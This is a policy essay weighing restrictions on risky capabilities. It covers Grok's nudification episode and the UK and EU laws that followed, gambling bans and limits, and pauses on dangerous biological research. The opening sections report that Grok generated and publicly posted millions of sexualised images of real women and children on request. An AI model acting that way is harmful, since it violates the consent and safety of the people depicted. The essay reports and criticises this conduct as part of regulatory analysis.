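On 29 December 2025, X released a feature that let users have Grok alter photographs of real people. Users asked it to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the period as nine days.

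The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images of adults and children in the 11 days to 8 January. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group classified a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted, with the help of AI, and counted 12,995 (65 percent) as sexualised.

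The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the 65 percent figure, so its accuracy depends mainly on what the group counted as sexualised and how well its AI classified the images. The figure for children is less certain because the estimate of 23,000 images out of 4.6 million is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. The image counts also don't show how many of the people pictured had agreed to be shown that way.

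xAI's repairs came in two steps, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. On 9 January the company restricted the feature to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could use it but left the capability as it was. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on editing pictures to undress people. The campaign group's count ends the day before the first step, so it can't show how well either one worked.

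Meanwhile, Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation disgusting and shameful, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). The company behind Grok added its further restrictions after his remarks. This suggests political pressure sped up the repair, though the company may already have been working on it.

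### Bans on nudification tools in the UK and the EU

The British government announced a ban on nudification tools on 18 December 2025, before the Grok episode, as IWF's *UK to ban deepfake AI 'nudification' apps* (2025) shows. The Grok controversy made lawmakers move faster. Parliament had already made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one, but the government did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after the controversy, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026).

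The wider ban is in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. It creates an offence aimed at nudification apps and requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). Another offence covers AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material, according to the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gave 29 June as the date the Act would take effect. Large British Acts often come into force in stages, so the offence on nudification apps may have begun to apply on a different date.

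The UK therefore bans tools made for digitally undressing people, which have almost no other purpose. General chatbots that can be misused in the same way stay legal, but their providers have a duty to prevent the misuse.

The EU put both kinds of product under one prohibition. A July 2026 regulation added two practices to those banned by Article 5 of the AI Act, and the bans have applied since 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which forbids selling or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other practice involves child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

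Lawmakers call this a ban, but providers may still sell a system that has adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The rule therefore requires providers of general image generators to repair their safeguards, but it effectively bans dedicated nudification apps, whose providers have little left to sell once the apps can no longer undress people.

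How strict this duty is will depend on what "adequate" means. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A percentage alone would be a poor standard for a product of Grok's size. If users had kept asking at the rate of early January, a safeguard that blocked 99 percent of sexualised images would still have let through about 30,000 in 11 days. In practice, many users would give up after a few refusals.

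### Legitimate use, marginal risk and speed of repair

| | Claude Fable 5 | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate use of the disputed capability | High, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers | Very low |
| Marginal risk | Disputed, with weaker models matching the reported result | Low if judged by what other tools could do, high if judged by how many people used it |
| Harm at the time of the restriction | None that Anthropic knew of | Millions of images already public |
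| Time to repair | 18 days from the order to the lifting of controls | 11 days to the first limit, 16 to the technical restrictions |
| Government response | Suspension for foreigners, which became a suspension for all | National blocks, then new laws |

A wide safety margin does more harm when the blocked capability has more legitimate uses. A filter for Grok can refuse every request to undress a real person without working out who has consented, which a photograph can't show, and the honest users it blocks lose little. A filter for Fable 5 that refused every question about software flaws would block the people who fix them. A narrow ban on sexualised images of real people can therefore be reasonable even if a filter could in theory be made more precise, while a similar ban on finding vulnerabilities would do a lot of damage.

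The Grok case also shows that the usual way of measuring marginal risk can miss convenience and a ready audience. Both can raise harm without any new capability, so an assessment has to count them. Apps that undress people in photographs existed years before Grok's feature, so the feature gave users little they couldn't already get. Under the rule in Anthropic's scale, which was not written for images, the capability gain would be close to zero and the scoring would stop there. Yet people made about 270,000 sexualised images a day once the tool was built into a social network they already used.

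Both companies hosted their products, so a fix could reach every user. Anderljung and Hazell had already described an image generator that refused to depict Joe Biden in a 2023 paper, so a lack of known methods for restricting pictures of real people does not explain the delay with Grok. With Fable 5, it is unclear how much of the 18 days went on building the classifier and how much on negotiation. Anthropic had earlier said it usually fixed a jailbreak in one to ten days.

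A two-week delay also mattered differently in each case. Each day before Grok was repaired added images that their subjects could not fully remove from circulation, because other people could copy them. Suspending Grok in the first days would have prevented harm that was certain and visible. The case for suspending Fable 5 depended on a possible attack, and nobody has published an estimate of how likely it was.

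## Before-and-after studies of gambling bans and limits

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was too short to show where its users went or whether attackers lost anything. Gambling restrictions have lasted for years, and governments have often counted players, money and calls for help before and after. Gambling also resembles many AI capabilities in that most users suffer little harm but a minority suffer a great deal. A meta-analysis cited in Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen's *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (2025) found that about 46 percent of the world's adults had gambled in the past year, but classed only 1.4 percent as problem gamblers. The share is far higher among users of some products. In England in 2018, 12.7 percent of the people who played machines in betting shops were problem gamblers, according to the Gambling Commission's *National Strategic Assessment 2020*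 (2020).

Governments have also used both bans and limits on very similar products, so the two can be compared.

| Rule | What it forbade | What stayed legal | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2007 | Privately run slot machines in public places | Other games, and new state-run machines from 2009 | Norwegian Gaming Authority |
| Belgium, 2018 | Selling loot boxes without a gambling licence | Loot boxes that players can't pay for | Belgian Gaming Commission |
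| Britain, 2019 | Stakes above £2 on certain betting-shop machines | The machines themselves | Gambling Commission |
| Britain, 2020 | Paying gambling companies by credit card | Gambling with other money | Gambling Commission, with help from payment firms |
| Britain, 2025 | Stakes above £5 a spin on online slots, or £2 for people aged 18 to 24 | Online slots with smaller stakes | Gambling Commission |
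| India, 2025 | All online games played for money | Online games without stakes | Central government |

### Norway removes its slot machines

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in places such as grocery shops and bus stations, run by more than 100 private companies. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) describes how the government restricted the machines in steps. From 1 July 2006 they could accept only coins. A year later, after losing a Supreme Court case, the companies had to remove them. In 2009 the state-owned company Norsk Tipping began installing about a fifth as many replacement machines. Players need a personal card to use these, so the system can stop anyone who reaches a fixed loss limit. Players can also set a lower limit or exclude themselves.

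*Changes in Norwegian gambling habits*, a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports that turnover on all recorded games fell from 42.4 billion kroner in 2005 to 19.0 billion in 2008, the one full year with neither the old machines nor the new ones. Turnover is everything players staked, including winnings they staked again. Players' losses fell less, from 11.7 billion to 7.9 billion, because slot players stake the same money many times.

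These figures give a rough measure of displacement. In 2005, slot machines accounted for 45 percent of losses, or about 5.3 billion kroner. Losses on all other games rose from 6.4 billion that year to 7.9 billion in 2008. If every krone of that increase came from former slot players, about 28 percent of the old slot losses moved elsewhere. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, so the true share within Norway's recorded market is likely to be lower. Turnover figures leave out foreign gambling websites, and including them could raise the share.

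Engebø and colleagues looked for that shift in telephone surveys of 28,251 people between 2005 and 2018. The share who had played slot machines in the past year fell from an average of 18.7 percent in 2005 to 2007 to 1.5 percent in 2008 to 2013. Over the same periods, the share who used foreign websites rose from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, and the share who played in bingo halls, where similar machines remained, rose from 1.7 to 2.3 percent. Together these increases equal about 7 percent of the fall in slot playing. These figures are shares of people, not money, and a few heavy gamblers can move a lot of money.

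A study that followed the same people found even less displacement. Lund (2009), in *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers*, questioned 1,293 adult slot players twice in 2007, before and after the machines disappeared. Afterwards the players, including the most active ones, gambled less often and had fewer problems. Lund found no sign of an illegal market in machines. The players also cut back on other games, perhaps because people who stop to use a slot machine often buy something else there. But the second round was only about four months after the ban, which gave people little time to find a replacement.

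### Did gambling problems fall in Norway?

Calls to the national gambling helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, a drop of nearly 70 percent. This was about twice the fall in losses, which suggests that the heaviest gamblers benefited more than average. In surveys using the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire, the share of adults at moderate risk or worse fell from 5.5 percent in 2005 to 3.6 percent in 2008.

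SINTEF found no such improvement. Using a different questionnaire, it estimated that 0.7 percent of the population were problem gamblers before the ban and 0.8 percent a year after it. So few people fall into this group that the rate would have had to halve or double before SINTEF could tell a real change from chance. The result is weak evidence that the ban failed, though it rules out a very large improvement.

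SINTEF's interviews are less favourable to the ban. SINTEF used newspaper advertisements to recruit 29 people with past or present gambling problems, 22 of whom had played slot machines. Of those 22, five had stopped before the ban, nine stopped or cut down sharply because of it, and eight gambled as much as before or more. Those eight had moved to online slots, bingo machines, online poker and bingo. People who answer such an advertisement may be worse off than other gamblers, so the proportions don't apply to everyone. Still, the interviews show that a ban can help many of the people it aims to protect while others find a substitute. Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems* reported a similar shift at treatment centres, where slot players fell from a majority of patients to a third as sports betting and online games took over.

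None of these studies had a comparison group of Norwegians who kept their machines. Gambling was also falling in Sweden and Denmark, which suggests that some of Norway's decline would have happened without the ban. However, Sweden's decline was gradual, while Norway's was steepest from 2005 to 2007, when the restrictions took effect. In Finland, gambling rose. *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway* (Rossow, 2014) lists other reasons for caution. People may call a helpline less as its novelty wears off, and fewer people were agreeing to answer surveys. In June 2010, only about 10 percent of the people telephone interviewers tried to reach took part.

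The evidence that the ban cut spending and slot playing is strong, because the changes were large and followed each step. The evidence that it reduced gambling problems is weaker. Rossow and Hansen (2016), in *Gambling and gambling policy in Norway*, reviewed the research and concluded that the restrictions reduced both spending and problem gambling. They also suggest that the policy was politically possible because newspapers had covered gambling harm heavily and the state compensated for the revenue lost when its monopoly took over.

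### What Norway's limits achieved

Norway tried a limit both before and after the ban. The first was a rule against using banknotes in slot machines. With that rule in place, players staked 10.4 billion kroner on the machines in the first half of 2007, the last six months before their removal, which is about 25 percent less than in an average half of 2005. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a review of studies of safer gambling products, reports that teenagers' gambling problems fell after the rule. The proportion of teenagers who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the proportion who gambled at least 20 times. Rossow found no change in problem gambling among adults at this stage, so the improvement among adults seems to have required removing the machines.

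Norway kept most of the ban's benefit after it introduced new machines with player cards and loss limits, which allowed some legal play. Total turnover rose from 19.0 billion kroner in 2008 to 21.6 billion in 2009, still about half the 2005 level. According to Rossow, helpline calls and gambling problems also rose after the new machines arrived, but did not return to their earlier levels. Norway cut the number of machines by four-fifths at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the loss limit and how much from having fewer machines.

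The state could enforce both rules with little effort because a slot machine in a grocery shop is easy to see, and the new machines all connect to a central server run by one company.

### Finland's evidence on displacement

Finland had the comparison group that Norway lacked. *The Effects of Limiting Access to Gambling* (Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) uses records from the state gambling monopoly, which identifies its players. It compares people who had played at a shop or bar that closed its machines in 2022 or 2023 with machine players whose usual places kept theirs. The first group's total gambling fell 5.9 percent relative to the second's, and its machine play fell 15.5 percent. About two-thirds of the money people had staked on the closed machines moved to machines elsewhere.

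On average, players shifted little of their play to other types of gambling. The heaviest-spending fifth shifted some, but still gambled less overall. This is good evidence that displacement can be partial even among the people most at risk, though the monopoly's records don't cover foreign websites. About half of Finnish online gambling takes place on those sites, and heavy gamblers are especially likely to use them.

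The two-thirds figure helps to explain why removing only some machines often has less effect than hoped. South Australia removed 2,168 machines, and gambling revenue there went up. *Using the Synthetic Control Method*, a study of a gambling ban and crime, reports that only 7.5 percent of 400 players surveyed said they had changed their habits. Norway removed every machine in ordinary shops at once, so a player whose usual machine disappeared could not use one in the next shop.

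The benefits of a temporary ban may also end with the ban. During the pandemic, Finnish officials closed gambling machines in one district but not in its neighbour. Gambling in the first district fell about 40 percent, then returned to the neighbour's trend after the machines reopened. When South Dakota switched off its gambling machines for three months, requests for help fell quickly. They rose when the machines came back, but to a lower level than before.

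### Britain cuts the stake on betting-shop machines

Fixed-odds betting terminals are machines in betting shops that offer games such as roulette. Until April 2019 a customer could stake £100 every 20 seconds, or £18,000 an hour. The government cut the maximum stake to £2, or £360 an hour.

It had already tried a milder repair. From 2015, customers who wanted to stake more than £50 had to use a loyalty card or pay at the counter. GambleAware's *FOBT £50 regulation analysis* describes an evaluation by the economists David Forrest and Ian McHale, based on data from the machine manufacturers. The number of £100 stakes fell sharply, but the economists concluded that the rule had not reduced harm among those players, so the fall in stakes alone would have been misleading evidence that the repair had worked.

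Losses on these machines fell sharply after the cut to £2. *Money lost to addictive FOBTs drops dramatically*, from the Christian Institute, which campaigns against gambling, quotes official figures of more than £1.1 billion lost in the year before the cut and £624 million in the year to September 2019. Half of that second year came before the cut, so the full effect was probably larger. The Gambling Commission reported that bookmakers were withdrawing the machines from the market. The limit worked as a ban on the product because the machines had depended on high stakes.

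These figures don't show how much gambling moved elsewhere. Before the cut, the government estimated that £1.3 billion of the £1.8 billion lost on the machines each year would go to other forms of gambling, The Independent reported. That would be 72 percent, far more than anything measured in Norway. The government was slow to arrange a study that could test this estimate. It paid £49,800 for a plan for an evaluation, and Contracts Finder (2019) shows that the work began on 10 April 2019, nine days after the new limit. That was too late to interview gamblers before the change. In March 2020 the pandemic closed the betting shops, which made it even harder to compare gambling before and after the limit.

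The cut was probably worthwhile even if much of the money moved elsewhere, because few other legal products on the high street let people lose money so quickly. The official estimate assumed that most of the spending would continue, and nobody has shown whether it did.

### Britain bans credit cards for gambling

On 14 April 2020 the Gambling Commission barred licensed companies from accepting credit cards, to stop people from gambling with money they didn't have. Lottery tickets bought with groceries were exempt. The rule was enforced well. According to the Gambling Commission's *Prohibition of gambling on credit cards* (2021), credit card payments to gambling companies fell to a very low level at one large bank, and the main digital wallets agreed to block money that came from a credit card.

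The effect on behaviour was less clear. The Commission surveyed 131 people who had gambled with credit cards before the ban. Because of the ban, 49 percent now gambled with their own money, and 15 percent had moved to other borrowing, such as overdrafts. People could also gamble with cash withdrawn on a credit card, which no gambling company or bank could trace. The Commission found no reports of people moving to unlicensed sites because of the ban, but it interviewed only 29 people in detail, and people who use illegal sites have reason not to say so.

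*Evaluation of the Credit Card Ban*, an independent study by the British social research organisation NatCen, compared five waves of survey data from before the ban with two from after it and added 34 interviews. Gamblers with few or no problems were more likely than those with moderate or serious problems to report cutting down their use of credit cards and borrowed money. Most people said their borrowing had not changed. The trade publication SBC News, in *NatCen* (2024), summed this up as "no impact on high-risk gamblers", which overstates the evidence. The ban began within weeks of the first lockdown, and NatCen concluded that it could not easily separate the effects of the two.

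The problem with Belgium's loot-box ban was enforcement. British companies obeyed their rule, but it covered only one way of borrowing, and others were easily available. The rule was meant only to make gambling with borrowed money a little harder, and it seems to have done that for casual gamblers.

### Britain limits stakes on online slots

Britain had no legal maximum stake for online slots until 9 April 2025, when it set a limit of £5 a spin. A £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 followed on 21 May. The government wanted to slow the losses of people who were suffering harm or at risk of it, according to RPC (2024), an official body that reviews the evidence behind new regulations.

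The Gambling Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026) compares October to December 2025 with the same months a year earlier. Companies' revenue from online slots rose 10 percent to £788 million, the number of spins rose 7 percent, and the number of active accounts rose 5 percent. The average account therefore lost about 5 percent more.

In January to March 2026, players had 8.9 million sessions of an hour or more, 12 percent fewer than a year before, although the total number of sessions rose 18 percent. Some companies had changed how they measured session length, which may explain part of the fall.

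The figures don't show whether the limit worked. It may have slowed the small group who used to stake large amounts while many casual players joined, so total revenue could have risen as harm fell. Or heavy players may have made more spins at lower stakes. Averages can't distinguish the two, and Britain has no comparison group because the rule applied to the whole country at once. The wider market was also growing. Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*, reported that online casino revenue rose 14.8 percent in the year to March 2026. NatCen is evaluating the limits with surveys, interviews and data from gambling companies. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*, promised a report by the end of 2026.

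The British limit restricts the size of each bet but not the number of bets, so a player can still lose any amount by playing for longer. Norway's player card limits total losses. Requiring smaller stakes on binary options would have had the same weakness as the British limit.

### Belgium's ban on loot boxes

Loot boxes are packages in video games that players buy without knowing what is inside. In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission decided that selling them without a gambling licence broke existing law and threatened companies with prosecution. Some large publishers complied. Electronic Arts, for example, stopped selling the currency that players used to buy packs in its FIFA football games.

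Phone games, however, often still had loot boxes after the ban. In a study published in 2023, the researcher Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium in mid-2022 and found that 82 still made money from randomised purchases. Xiao had no count from before the ban, so the study can't measure the change directly. But an earlier count by Xiao and colleagues found loot boxes in 77 of the top 100 iPhone games in Britain, which had no ban. The two counts used slightly different definitions, but there is no sign that Belgium's ban changed the games on people's phones.

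Belgium failed to enforce its ban, and most loot boxes stayed available, so the result is little evidence about whether banning them would reduce harm. Norway's inspectors dealt with machines in shops, while Belgium's regulator had to check software from companies all over the world that could change their games at any time. Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that a ban is cheap to enforce holds only if somebody checks for violations, and in Belgium anyone could have found them by opening the app store.

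Xiao warned against blanket bans unless the regulator is willing and able to enforce them strictly. A badly enforced ban can be worse than a modest rule, since parents may assume that the games their children play no longer contain loot boxes. Companies that obey the ban also lose sales to those that don't.

### India's ban on online games played for money

India's Parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act in August 2025. It forbids companies to offer, advertise or process payments for online games played for money, whether the games depend on skill or luck. Companies' managers can go to prison for up to three years, but players commit no offence. The government estimated that 450 million people were losing about 200 billion rupees a year on such games.

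Several of the largest companies, including the fantasy sports platform Dream11, stopped their money games within days, before the Act took effect. They had grounds to challenge it, because Indian courts had long treated games of skill as lawful business and the constitution leaves gambling to the states. Companies sued in several High Courts, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court took over the cases.

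The quick closures show that a ban can work almost at once on well-known companies with offices, bank accounts and staff in the country, but not that people stopped playing. Foreign websites were already taking bets from Indians, and a company that has ignored Indian law for years has little reason to obey a new one. The ban on processing payments is the part of the Act most likely to affect these sites, because the payments often pass through banks the government can control. Norway also barred payments to foreign gambling companies, and Engebø and colleagues think this and a ban on marketing probably helped keep use of foreign sites stable.

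Bank records could show how much play has moved offshore. *UKGC Study* (2026) describes how the British regulator used them to find people who had repeatedly paid illegal gambling sites. Of these people, 91 percent also used licensed companies, and 45 percent had scores that indicate problem gambling. People who use illegal sites are therefore far from typical players. In Britain, most of them still have some contact with companies that must check on their customers, but an Indian player who moves to a foreign site has no licensed company to go back to.

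## Case histories of pauses on dangerous biological research

Since 1974, scientists and governments have paused dangerous biological research several times while they decided whether containment was good enough. Containment means the measures that keep a dangerous organism inside a laboratory, such as sealed cabinets, filtered air and trained staff. They have had to judge it in advance because a laboratory accident that starts a pandemic would be so rare that researchers could not compare counts before and after a rule changed, as they could with gamblers and their losses.

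### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. The bacteria belonged to a species that lives in the human gut, so some biologists feared that an altered strain, such as one carrying genes from a virus that causes cancer in animals, might escape and infect people.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off the recombinant DNA experiments that worried the group most. They conceded that they had no evidence of harm, only a judgement that harm was possible. They wanted the pause to last until researchers understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

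In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the paused research on recombinant DNA could resume if the containment for each experiment matched its estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed biological containment as well as physical barriers. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which would protect people even if somebody made a mistake.

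The participants at Asilomar kept a few experiments off limits because they didn't trust any containment then available to hold the most dangerous organisms. They replaced a broad suspension with repaired safeguards for most of the work and a narrower suspension for the rest.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at local universities for several months while a panel of residents studied whether it should proceed, then allowed it with a few extra conditions. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as researchers found the experiments safer than they had feared. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and reduce administrative requirements for low-risk research.

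It is hard to say whether the pause on recombinant DNA research prevented any harm, though people often cite Asilomar as a model. Recombinant DNA has caused no known epidemic, which is what one would expect if containment worked, but also if the organisms were harmless all along. The pause was unusually easy to keep, since few laboratories had the technique and the people running them knew one another. The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting dealt with accidents, not deliberate misuse.

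### Bird flu and the pauses of 2012 and 2014

In late 2011 the public learned that two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to predict how flu will behave in people. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The groups wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic, so that health officials could recognise dangerous strains early. Critics warned that an accident with the altered virus could start a pandemic.

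In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this work for 60 days so that governments could discuss it. The pause lasted a year. When the researchers ended it, they said work should restart only in countries that had settled the conditions for it. The United States had not yet done so. Canada required labs to handle such viruses at the highest of the four standard biosafety levels, while the United States chose the third level with extra precautions.

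A series of accidents led to the next pause. In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) admitted that it had exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax that might still have been alive, and that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Nobody fell ill, and neither mistake involved an altered virus, but the accidents suggested that universities could make similar mistakes.

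In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The pause covered work that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It was to last until the government had weighed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. NIH's director later said the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had let ten of them resume. Five of those ten were on MERS, which was killing people at the time.

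### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

While the funding pause was in force, scientists published estimates of the risk that differed by a factor of more than three million.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published the higher figure in 2014, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Their estimate is a product of two numbers:

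1. US laboratories working at the third biosafety level had recorded four accidental infections of staff in about 2,044 laboratory-years. A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year, so the rate is about 0.2 percent a year.
2. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would start a global epidemic.

Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby then multiplied this by the deaths a flu pandemic might cause, which depend on how many people catch the virus and how many of them it kills, and got 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

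Fouchier replied in 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. He objected to applying an average for all laboratories to one with much stronger protection. His staff worked with sealed cabinets and breathing equipment, were vaccinated against flu and could take antiviral drugs after an accident. He also pointed out that none of the four recorded infections involved a virus, and that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people.

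Most of the gap comes from how much credit each side gave to these extra protections. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave almost none, because their infection rate came from ordinary laboratories. Fouchier reduced the risk separately for each protection and multiplied the reductions together, which is correct only if the protections fail independently. Suppose there are three, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in 1,000. But if a careless or badly trained worker also disables all three at once one time in 100, the chance that all three fail rises to about one in 90. The CDC's accidents were of this kind, because staff believed their samples were harmless and did not use the protections they had.

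The higher estimate has weaknesses too. It rests on four infections, and chance alone could easily have produced two or eight. It also assumes that an altered flu virus would spread among people as easily as a natural pandemic strain, which nobody could test safely.

NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for a fuller assessment, completed in 2016. Gryphon declined to give an overall probability of a pandemic because it judged that nobody had good enough data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Laboratories had no common system for reporting them. Gryphon instead assessed marginal risk by comparing altered viruses with the natural strains that laboratories already kept. The added risk varied greatly between experiments, and for many it was small.

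This approach helped officials decide which experiments to worry about, though it did not settle who was right about the 0.2 percent. The government's biosecurity advisers concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight. The dispute over absolute risk mattered less once officials were deciding which projects to examine individually.

### From case-by-case review to a funding ban

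In December 2017, The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* reported that NIH was lifting the funding ban and adding an extra layer of review for the riskiest proposals. Reviewers had to find, among other things, that the benefits justified the risks, that the laboratory could do the work safely, and that no safer method would answer the same question. The last condition resembles the tests for banning a product, except that researchers had to show there was no safer alternative before they could do the dangerous work.

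The government replaced this system in May 2024 with a single policy for dangerous pathogens and research that people could misuse, and gave institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

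NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) shows that the agency had its first measures ready within two days. In June 2025 NIH told researchers that it would not consider requests for exceptions. This was stricter than the 2014 pause, in which almost half the projects got exceptions.

The replacement took 441 days instead of 120. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, sorts experiments into two main groups:

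- **Dangerous gain-of-function research** gets no federal money. An experiment falls in this group if it aims at one of seven outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of reaching one by accident, and serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an organism more transmissible and helping it resist treatment.
- **Potential dangerous gain-of-function research** could lead to one of the same outcomes. A single independent body has to review it and confirm that it doesn't belong in the first group.

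The policy also cuts off federal money for life-science research involving countries or institutions that the government lists as a concern.

Researchers in the second group must submit a risk mitigation plan that changes the experiment so that it is no longer dangerous gain-of-function research. Better containment does not make a prohibited experiment eligible, whereas the Asilomar guidelines let scientists do riskier work in better laboratories. The policy's stated reason is that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, but the policy gives no estimate of either.

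The American Society for Microbiology prefers the older approach. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease.

Other critics object to the wording. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that it will confuse people about what they may do, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Lipsitch, one of these scientists, says in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. A footnote, for example, requires officials to weigh the possible benefit of new medicines against the harm without specifying how much benefit would be enough. ASPR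 (2026), the preparedness office in the US health department, describes the policy as a single clear standard.

The projects that NIH paused in 2025 suggest how broad the definition is. There were 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes, and a study of how the disease becomes resistant could meet that part of the definition. The 2014 pause was much narrower and named three kinds of virus.

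The ban is narrow in other respects. It applies only to federally funded research, and the White House acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would need new legislation. It also excludes purely computational research, including AI models that design biological agents, unless a listed country or institution is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor this field instead. A federally funded biologist could therefore be allowed to design an organism on a computer but not to make it.

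### How the pauses ended

| Pause | Stated condition for ending it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to the NIH guidelines |
| H5N1, 2012 | 60 days of discussion | 12 months, and longer in the United States |
| US funding, 2014 | An assessment of risks and benefits, and a new policy | 38 months |
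| US funding, 2025 | A new policy, agency guidance and a review body | More than 18 months and continuing in November 2026 |

Only the 1974 pause had an end condition that depended on whether the danger was under control. The others depended on whether people had finished discussions or written rules. Such a condition is easy to check, but officials can meet it without making anything safer, and safe projects have to wait if officials are slow.

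NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the current suspension will end once agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. Projects in the "potential" group can then go to that body for review, while dangerous gain-of-function research stays banned. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 and 180 days, which fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still described the flagged research as paused.

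The permanent part of the ban has no set condition for ending it, though the whole policy is reviewed at least every four years. Even a laboratory that invented much better containment would have to persuade the White House to rewrite the ban's definition.

None of these pauses shows how often a pause prevents a disaster. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure of 0.1 percent per laboratory-year is right, stopping ten laboratories for three years has about a 3 percent chance of preventing a pandemic. There is about a 97 percent chance that no pandemic would have started in those laboratories anyway, so three years without one is almost no evidence of whether the pause was worthwhile. The losses are just as hard to see, because nobody knows what the 11 projects that got no exception after 2014 would have found.

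### Mirror life

The clearest claim that no containment can be good enough is about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many molecules in living things are either left-handed or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, the handedness of all these molecules would be reversed.

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against making mirror bacteria. Their *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, came with a long technical report. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems evolved to recognise natural bacteria and might not detect mirror ones, and that the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants, and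 spread in the environment like an invasive species.

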